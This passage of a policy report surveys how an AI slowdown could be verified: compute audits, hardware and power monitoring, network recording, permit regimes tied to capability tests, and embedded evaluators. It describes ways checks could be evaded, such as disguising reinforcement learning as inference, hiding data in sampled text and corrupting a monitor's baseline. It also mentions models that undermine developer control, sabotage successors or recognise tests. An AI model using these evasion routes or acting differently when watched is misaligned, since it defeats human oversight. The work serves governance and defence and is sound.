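The company next converts the hours run by its different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The choice of conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers and 100,000 newer chips for research. If it counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, research takes 71 per cent of its compute. If it counts each one as 2, the share is 67 per cent.

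Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) had already warned that such ambiguities could create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds. They call for accounting standards that are hard to game and consistent across companies and countries.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capabilities research from everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer. The main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running internal inference for any of these.

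In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent to serving customers, 4 per cent to classifiers that detect misuse and 4 per cent to other research, while 7 per cent is idle. Some of the work for customers also produces text that the company trains on. They count that work, 2 per cent of all compute, as a contribution to capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent.

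The drawback of this broad definition is that a limit on capabilities research would also limit some safety research, whereas Casper and colleagues want accounting rules that do not discourage companies from reducing risk. A narrow definition seems worse, because a company could then describe almost any experiment as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the "non-capabilities" category to make large gains in capability.

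To discourage false labels, each report would describe about 30 projects from that category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a share *f* of the category's compute carries a false label, the chance that at least one of *n* random samples includes it is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a company mislabels 10 per cent of the category, 30 samples from a single report have a 96 per cent chance of including a false project. If it mislabels 2 per cent, the chance is 45 per cent, but new samples are drawn every two weeks. An auditor might still not recognise a false project from its description, which the company writes, and would also need to see the code behind it.

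### Publishing and auditing the result

The published report would give the overall allocation, explain how the company and its auditor arrived at it, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then moving to financial disclosures or to a law with stronger penalties. The move matters because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, a trivial sum for a company that spends billions on chips. Even with stronger penalties, executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. But a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them internally before publishing them.

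Dean and Larsen do not think this basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is an estimate, not the result of a trial audit. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail".

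Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on whether it applies to all of a company's compute or only to the reported figure for capabilities research. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or 2.9 per cent of the 2.4 billion chip-hours that a company with 1 million H100s has over 100 days. If the auditor could be wrong about 6 per cent of all the company's compute, they could miss two such runs. The error would matter much less if it applied only to the capabilities research figure. If that figure were 15 per cent, the limit that Dean and Larsen propose, the error would be less than one percentage point of total compute. In either case, the disclosure is better evidence of a company's overall pace than that it has not done a particular training run.

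### Research on somebody else's chips

A company can also meet its limit by moving research onto chips it doesn't own. It might rent them from a cloud provider, or pay to use a rival's model for its own research. In Lifland's version, a model does AI research while appearing to work for an outside customer, and the company then gets the results. Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and false labels, because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. They would have the company state explicitly in each report that it does neither.

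Cloud providers could check part of that statement. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied developers who split or alter their workloads to avoid regulation. Using realistic assumptions about what a cloud provider can do, they derived a method for detecting this and are fairly optimistic about it. But a provider sees only its own customers, so if a developer spread its work over several clouds, the providers would have to compare records. The problem shrinks as more companies join the scheme, because research that one company hides should then appear in another's log as work for a customer.

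### Inspecting a rival's data centres

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things people can verify today or in the near future. That seems fair for a company that opens its records. It is much less certain for the United States and China, since each would regard the other's access to its code and transcripts as espionage, and each could use the resources of a state to deceive inspectors.

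Inspectors would have several methods available, which reveal different things.

| Method | What it can prove | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | The number, type and wiring of the chips, and whether they are on | The layout and equipment of the site | Usable now |
| Limits on network speed | That separate groups of chips are not training a large model together | Almost none | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
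| Recording of network traffic | What data went in and out, once inspectors have checked samples | Very little, if the owner keeps the data | Designs and early engineering |
| Power measurements | Whether activity fits the declared kind of work | The general pattern of activity | Laboratory test |
| Re-running samples | That declared work produced the declared results | Code, data and weights, unless a secure site protects them | Needs secure computing sites |
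| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | What a chip computes and which chips it connects to | Little, if the hardware is secure | Needs development and testing |

Physical inspection requires the least technology. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access can often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet. Inspectors can count the chips and trace the cables, and cameras can record any changes to the wiring between visits. The inspectors would learn something about how the owner designs its data centres but would not need to see any code.

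Inspectors cannot tell which program a rack is running by looking at it. If other measurements leave them in doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the power cut and have inspectors confirm that the chips stay off.

The technical tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), an overview by the forum writer David (in Somerville), who is not a specialist. He writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them turn back on. A shutdown suits a ban much better than a moderate slowdown, which is supposed to leave products running. A slowdown between rival states, though milder, therefore needs these tools sooner than a ban does.

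### Slowing and recording the network

Large training runs need much more network capacity than inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights. A group of chips that serves customers receives questions and sends back text, which is a tiny amount of data by comparison. Scher and Thiergart consider exploiting this difference especially promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

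As a rough calculation, a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces an update of 2 terabytes. A connection of 1 megabyte per second can carry more than 150,000 words of text every second but would take 23 days to send one update, and a training run needs many thousands of them. A group of 128 H100s working alone would complete only about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days.

Inspectors could enforce this with physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, without seeing any code. The weakness is distributed training. Researchers keep finding ways to compress the updates or send them less often, so the limits would need a generous margin and regular revision.

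Inspectors can also record what passes through the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way to capture raw evidence of how a cluster uses its compute. Inspectors can then check the owner's declarations against this record. The method does not determine whether the work was allowed, and it cannot find undeclared chips.

The obvious difficulty is that the traffic contains trade secrets and customers' data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a way around it by separating the collection of evidence from its examination:

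1. A simple device on the network cable copies the traffic and computes a hash, which is a short code that identifies the data without revealing them.
2. The inspectors receive the hash, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner must produce data that match them.
4. A computer with no outside connection examines those data inside the owner's facility and reports only whether the work followed the rules.

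The owner cannot change the record afterwards undetected, because altered data would no longer match the hash. Nor can the owner predict which parts the inspectors will choose. Random sampling also keeps the cost low. Under this design, neither government has to trust a chip the other built. Each uses its own small devices for the security-critical steps, while ordinary fast hardware does the heavy computing. The devices are useful only if all traffic passes through them, so inspectors still have to look for cables that bypass them.

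### Telling training from inference by power use

A chip's electricity use follows different patterns during training and inference. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify work from such measurements if a state was trying to deceive inspectors. They thought it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let the inspectors collect correctly labelled examples.

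Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since tested a similar approach. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current without touching the wire, to record 23.4 hours of a GPU's current while it was idle, training or running inference. He then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, which in this experiment was inference and idling. The model raised an alarm whenever the current differed too much from that of permitted work, so it did not need examples of forbidden work.

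The test included five strategies for disguising training. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, disguised or not. When the chip alternated between hidden training and declared inference, a continuous monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are impressive, but a data centre is much larger. If each chip in a cluster of 29,000 had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 3,300 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised them together or for a long time, as they would during a real training run. Only a larger test can show whether this works at scale with many kinds of customer traffic.

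Kimpson also found a more troubling weakness, which is that the monitor learns what is normal from a recording the owner helps to produce. If the recording leaves out idle time, the mistake is obvious because the monitor then flags almost all idling as suspicious. But if the owner secretly runs training during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat it as normal. It will then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors could guard against this by supervising the recording themselves, on machines whose programs they have checked. This requires the temporary access to code that Scher and Thiergart had in mind.

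*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs provide little telemetry (measurements from inside the chip) that an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced owner can modify the chips. It explores a different approach, in which the chip performs special calculations whose timing and memory use give clues to how much real work it is doing. Such a test would be better at showing how heavily a chip is being used than at identifying the task.

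### Reinforcement learning that looks like inference

Power and network measurements both depend on telling training apart from inference, which reinforcement learning makes harder. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take a large share of the compute. A data centre could therefore do much of the computing needed to improve a model while appearing to serve customers. A power monitor that treats inference as normal would not flag this, and a connection fast enough to carry customers' text could also carry the attempts.

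Company auditors can trace whether the output of inference is used for training. Dean and Larsen's log records this, and they count generating attempts for a model to train on as internal inference, not as service to customers. Foreign inspectors cannot read such a log, so they have to make it difficult to move the attempts out of the data centre and to the chips that update the weights.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a cheater could use those choices to hide other data inside an innocent-looking answer. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes that inspectors repeat the calculation with the same random numbers, since any answer altered to carry a message will differ from theirs. The paper proposes using this check to reduce the hidden share of the traffic to below 0.01 per cent. To smuggle out one page of text, a cheater would then have to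 send at least 10,000 pages of genuine answers.

Recomputation shows that an answer is genuine, but it does not show whether the customer is a front company that orders useful attempts openly and passes them to a developer. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include identity checks on compute providers' customers, which would help with this.

The same essay estimates that governments might need about a year to put its measures in place, and that developers would then need at least another year to invent training methods that avoid them, if they could at all. That estimate assumes AI does not greatly speed up research in the meantime. By late 2026, recursive self-improvement has made this a weak assumption.

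### Re-running samples of declared work

The most direct way to check a declaration is to repeat the declared work and compare the results. Koopmanschap and Barten trace this idea to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, which also introduced "proof of training", a way to verify what a developer ran without making its secrets public. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. A verifier picks a stretch of training between two copies at random, reruns it from the first copy and checks that it produces the second. The verifier knows how much compute each stretch requires, and can add these amounts to get the total for the run.

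The formula for random samples applies here too. If 1 per cent of the declared jobs are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many jobs there are, so re-running them can take little computing power even for a very large data centre.

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because different chips add up numbers in slightly different orders. This causes tiny rounding differences that grow over a long run, so an honest developer could fail the test. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, from researchers at Stanford University, addresses this problem for an auditor who repeats a client's training. The researchers wanted customers who pay for training to know that they received what they ordered, and an arms-control inspector needs much the same assurance.

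Re-running exposes more than any other method, because the verifier needs the code, the data and the weights. Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order". The system overview instead proposes re-running the work on isolated computers at the owner's site. It includes zero-knowledge proofs only as a backup. These prove mathematically that a computation followed the rules and reveal nothing else about it, but the technique is not mature enough for this purpose.

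Even a perfect match proves only that the declared work took place, and the chips may have done other work as well. Scher and Thiergart address this with compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that the chip-hours left over after the declared work are too few for a violation. This resembles a company audit, except that inspectors have to establish each item without reading the log.

Erasing the machines' memory can support the balance, since a hidden program and its results have to be stored somewhere. *Memory Wipes*, a paper by the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports initial experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips and estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to overwrite. Without the disks, the estimate falls to about 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would therefore take up 14 per cent of the machine's time with the disks and 0.4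 per cent without them. Owners could get closer to the shorter time by keeping the disks outside the racks that inspectors monitor, but the inspectors would then have to control what the racks load from them.

### Building the checks into the hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts what the chip does. The version that Scher and Thiergart describe in most detail puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if somebody tried to tamper with it. Inspectors would learn whether the chip followed the rules without seeing its contents.

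Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one such device in less than two years, and that owners could then fit it to existing chips rather than wait for a new generation with the feature built in. Other mechanisms give outsiders more control. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless somebody renews its permission to run, and a kill switch can disable it immediately. These would reduce the need for resident inspectors, but governments are unlikely to welcome a device that lets a rival turn off their data centres.

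Getting both countries to trust the device is harder than engineering it. China has reason to fear that a secure processor built by an American company contains a backdoor, and the United States has reason to fear that one built by China gives false reports. The design in the system overview avoids this problem by relying on simple devices outside the chip that both sides can cross-check. That seems the better choice for the next few years, because it works with chips already installed and doesn't require either side to trust a complicated design.

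### Prototypes and layers

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August 2026, describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. The results published so far, such as those for Kimpson's power monitor and Amodo Design's memory wipes, come from tests of single parts of a system. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would need years of research before anybody could use them. Some are now further along, but nobody has shown that a complete system can withstand a state determined to deceive it.

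Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes that Lucid, which develops verification technology, build and repair a verification system while a government-funded institute tries to break it. The institute would not show Lucid its plans in advance. Its attacks would include false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering, and it would publish both failures and successes. Lucid's target is an error of no more than 10 per cent, which is looser than Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent but would be measured by independent attackers.

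Every method has a known weakness, so most serious proposals combine several. The 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues is among the most thorough. It includes all seven methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list in their comparison for verifying chip activity and auditing training runs: resident inspectors, surprise inspections, cameras, monitors on the chips, monitors outside them, proof of training and re-running. The proposal also relies on whistleblowers and interviews, which do not depend on any device.

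Several layers of checks help because a cheater has to get past all of them. If a hidden training run has a 30 per cent chance of escaping each of three independent checks, it has less than a 3 per cent chance of escaping all three. It must also stay undetected for as long as it lasts. Detection does not have to be certain to deter a government, as long as the chance of discovery, multiplied by the harm from being discovered, exceeds what the government expects to gain.

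Multiplying the checks' chances of failure is valid only if the checks fail for different reasons. An owner who controls the machines while inspectors install their equipment could tamper with the power records and hide a network cable on the same day. The people who install the monitors should therefore not be the only ones who check them, and some of the evidence should come from staff, electricity suppliers or others who have no part in running the equipment.

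## Making permission to train depend on tests for dangerous capabilities

An audit can show that a company used 10^26 FLOP to train a model, but not whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, usually through cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control or automated AI research. Until recently, outsiders often ran these tests only on the finished model, shortly before its release. Under a stricter system, testing would start much earlier, and the results would determine whether training could continue.

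Making permission depend on tests suits a moderate slowdown because it delays a developer only when there is a reason to. But it relies heavily on the tests, which were designed to inform companies' decisions rather than determine them.

### The steps from notice to release

No government runs the whole procedure, though most of its parts appear in existing laws or in proposals from 2026. In order, it would work like this:

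1. The developer notifies a regulator before starting a run that it expects to exceed the reporting threshold. The notice gives the planned compute, dates and data centres, which inspectors can compare with the register of chips.
2. The developer predicts what the model will be able to do, mainly from smaller models, and explains how it will respond if the prediction is too low. An outside assessor reviews this plan and tries to break into the systems that will hold the weights. If the assessor succeeds, the run does not start until the developer has fixed the problem.
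3. At set points during training, the developer saves a copy of the unfinished model and the assessor tests it.
4. The regulator reads the assessor's findings and decides whether the developer may continue, must add safeguards first, or must stop.
5. Before staff or AI agents inside the company put the model to work, the assessor tests it again, together with the systems that will monitor it.
6. Before release, the assessor tests the finished product and tries to get around its safeguards.

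The assessor measures and the regulator decides. The company can always stop on its own initiative, but it can't overrule a decision to stop. To keep these decisions from becoming a negotiation, the regulator would publish in advance what each kind of result leads to, for example:

| Test result | During training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the danger level | Continue to the next test | Allow | Allow |
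| Close to it, or unclear | Halt while the assessor tests further | Allow for a small, monitored group | Delay |
| Above it, with adequate safeguards | Continue under tighter security | Allow with monitoring, but not for AI research | Allow with the safeguards in place |
| Above it, without adequate safeguards | Stop and lock away the weights | Forbid | Forbid |

The second row is likely to matter most, because real test results are often unclear. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the company's danger level, but could not rule it out, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

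More frequent tests shorten the periods of unexamined training but can delay the run. Suppose the assessor tests a run of 10^26 FLOP at 10^25 FLOP and at each doubling after that. A steady 100-day run would reach these points on days 10, 20, 40 and 80, so the model would train unexamined for 40 days between the last two tests. If training halted for two weeks at each test, the four tests would add 56 days. If it continued while the assessor spent those two weeks testing a saved copy, the model would receive another 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training before anybody knew the result. A reasonable compromise is to keep training if the previous result was clearly safe and to halt if it was close. The developer can resume a halted run from the saved copy and use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

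The rules must also specify what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If developers may then go ahead, an understaffed regulator cannot stop training runs it has not reviewed, but if they must wait, it can hold up the whole industry by doing nothing. Permission could be automatic when the test results are clearly safe and require the regulator's signature otherwise.

### Why the trigger is measured in compute

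Training compute is a good way to choose which models to examine, but it is a poor basis for judging them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls for using a compute threshold to select models for further scrutiny. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, when there are no capabilities to test yet, and an auditor can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies this scrutiny.

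A model's average error falls smoothly and predictably as training compute grows, but the effect of compute on particular abilities is much harder to predict. The article gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions could do almost no arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. That may be so, but success in a real attack can also be all-or-nothing, because malware that nearly works is no use to an attacker. A regulator who knew only how much compute was used could easily miss the point at which a dangerous skill appeared.

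Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what counts as training. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 on generating training data and on reinforcement learning. The model is below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP if only pre-training counts, but 20 per cent above it if the other work counts too. The broader definition is better, because reinforcement learning often turns a model's general knowledge into the ability to carry out a long task.

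Any fixed threshold, like a compute cap, also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, as research cited in the article found, then in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP by using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold now in law. Regulators therefore need the power to lower the threshold, or to examine a model below it when they have reason to worry about that model.

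### What current laws require

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

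| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status | Strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, including data generation and fine-tuning | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Withdrawal from the EU market, and fines |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
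| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal law | None | None | Biden's reporting rule ended in January 2025 | None |

None of these laws requires developers to get permission before training a model. A developer in California must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, but it sets its own danger thresholds, which nobody has to approve. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European rules go further, since the Commission can demand access to a model and have it taken off the market, but a developer can keep training after notifying the Commission.

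The American state laws may not last. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws without creating any new regulator. Congress had not enacted it by July. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues instead that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued.

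### Aircraft rules and a morally binding accord

The proposal closest to a permit is Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. It compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Either a government agency or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government would run the tests. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of these four risks and with protections against political favouritism.

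He says he previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless tests and missed the real risks. He now thinks the danger is clear enough to justify binding rules, and cites the hacking skills of his company's Claude Mythos Preview model.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because a model, unlike an aircraft on the factory floor, can do damage before its maker sells it to anyone. A power to block release comes too late to prevent that. Amodei himself seems to have moved towards controls that apply before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law that would combine risk assessments, tests and resident evaluators with "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement and a wider duty to pace development.

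The White House chose a much lighter approach. Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (Super intelligence is the administration's new name for AI of any kind.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

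- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

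The Accord is broader than Amodei's June plan in one way, because its controls apply during training. But it creates no legal duty, and none of its layers includes a test result at which a company must stop. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that the Accord refers vaguely to future laws, which leaves room for tougher rules. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

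### A ceiling on risk

Compute, capabilities and safeguards are all proxies for the chance of a catastrophe, which the AI Futures Project suggests regulating directly. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the risk that a company's operations will pose over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a maximum, such as a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

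A company could meet the limit in whatever way cost it least. It might slow down, choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow, or withdraw a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. Under a limit on compute, the last two would not count towards compliance. A developer that found a truly safe method could also move faster.

The 1 per cent figure comes from an illustration in which three companies compete and full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It admits that the 1 per cent limit is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1 per cent risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the possible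 harm is human extinction instead of a plane crash.

A monthly limit on risk also lets the total risk grow over time. If each of the three companies ran a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of a catastrophe would be 30 per cent after one year and 66 per cent after three. A slowdown that lengthened the dangerous period would need a lower monthly limit to be worthwhile.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure such a risk to within a percentage point. Suppose three assessors put it at 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4 per cent. The company must act if the estimates are combined by taking the simple average, 1.2 per cent, but may carry on if the median, 0.8 per cent, is used. The AI Futures Project points out that a recent industry-wide risk report by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, contains no such numerical estimates.

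The group also expects companies to put pressure on the assessors, and warns that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. This is easy to imagine, since Axios has called the head of one leading developer a "MAGA bogeyman". A compute limit is cruder, but it applies equally to every company. Because people have little practice making these estimates, assessors should publish them for a few years before a government makes permission to train depend on them.

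### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these schemes need outsiders who can see what happens inside a company. Amodei called for embedding outside evaluators as the first step of his September plan. He cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) conceded that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. A team from METR followed in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

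METR's first results, three weeks later, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company had told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

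This is a useful finding that no outsider could have made from public documents. It also shows why a sharp threshold would be hard to apply. If the law restricted a company once AI had doubled the speed of its research, a regulator with an estimate of 1.97 and wide uncertainty could not tell whether the restriction applied.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public could not check its reasoning. That may be an acceptable compromise for the public, since publishing details of how to speed up AI research could work against a slowdown. A regulator deciding whether to permit a training run would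 need to see the full version.

OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

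This is less than OpenAI had promised. Altman pledged "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that their access was much more restrictive than promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that outside researchers had warned the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. An assessor in a voluntary pilot can only complain about missing access, but a permit system could treat it as a failed test.

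### Whom the assessors depend on

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Few candidates are entirely free of such ties. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like ordinary contracting, with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience.

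Even an assessor with no financial ties to a company needs its consent to get access, and may hesitate to publish something that would stop the company from inviting it back. Amodei proposes that the government authorise assessors, which would help to keep out incompetent ones. Developers could still choose the most lenient authorised assessor, much as banks before 2008 could choose the agency that gave them the most favourable credit ratings. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessors itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

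Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

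Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and an employee could misuse contact with an evaluator. But other employees may well become more careful about what they tell evaluators. Under OpenAI's pilot, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A law could give employees more protection by listing what they may always tell an evaluator, so that they don't have to guess.

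### What the tests can miss

A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the ability exists, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. Getting a model to perform at its best, called elicitation, takes skill, suitable software tools and many attempts. If a model can complete a cyberattack in 5 per cent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once will probably see a failure. In 50 attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers need to allow many attempts because attackers can try as often as they like.

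Rare misbehaviour is even harder to rule out. As with samples of declared jobs, 300 trials without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of just under 1 per cent. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day could fail at nearly 10,000 of them.

A model's abilities can also improve after the test if developers fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task), connect it to new tools or let it reason for longer. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the improvements it surveyed raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Permission should therefore apply to a particular model with particular tools, and a major change to either should require a new test. Assessors should also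 leave a safety margin, because a later test cannot undo a leak of the model's weights.

The hardest problem for a permit system is that models can often recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then.

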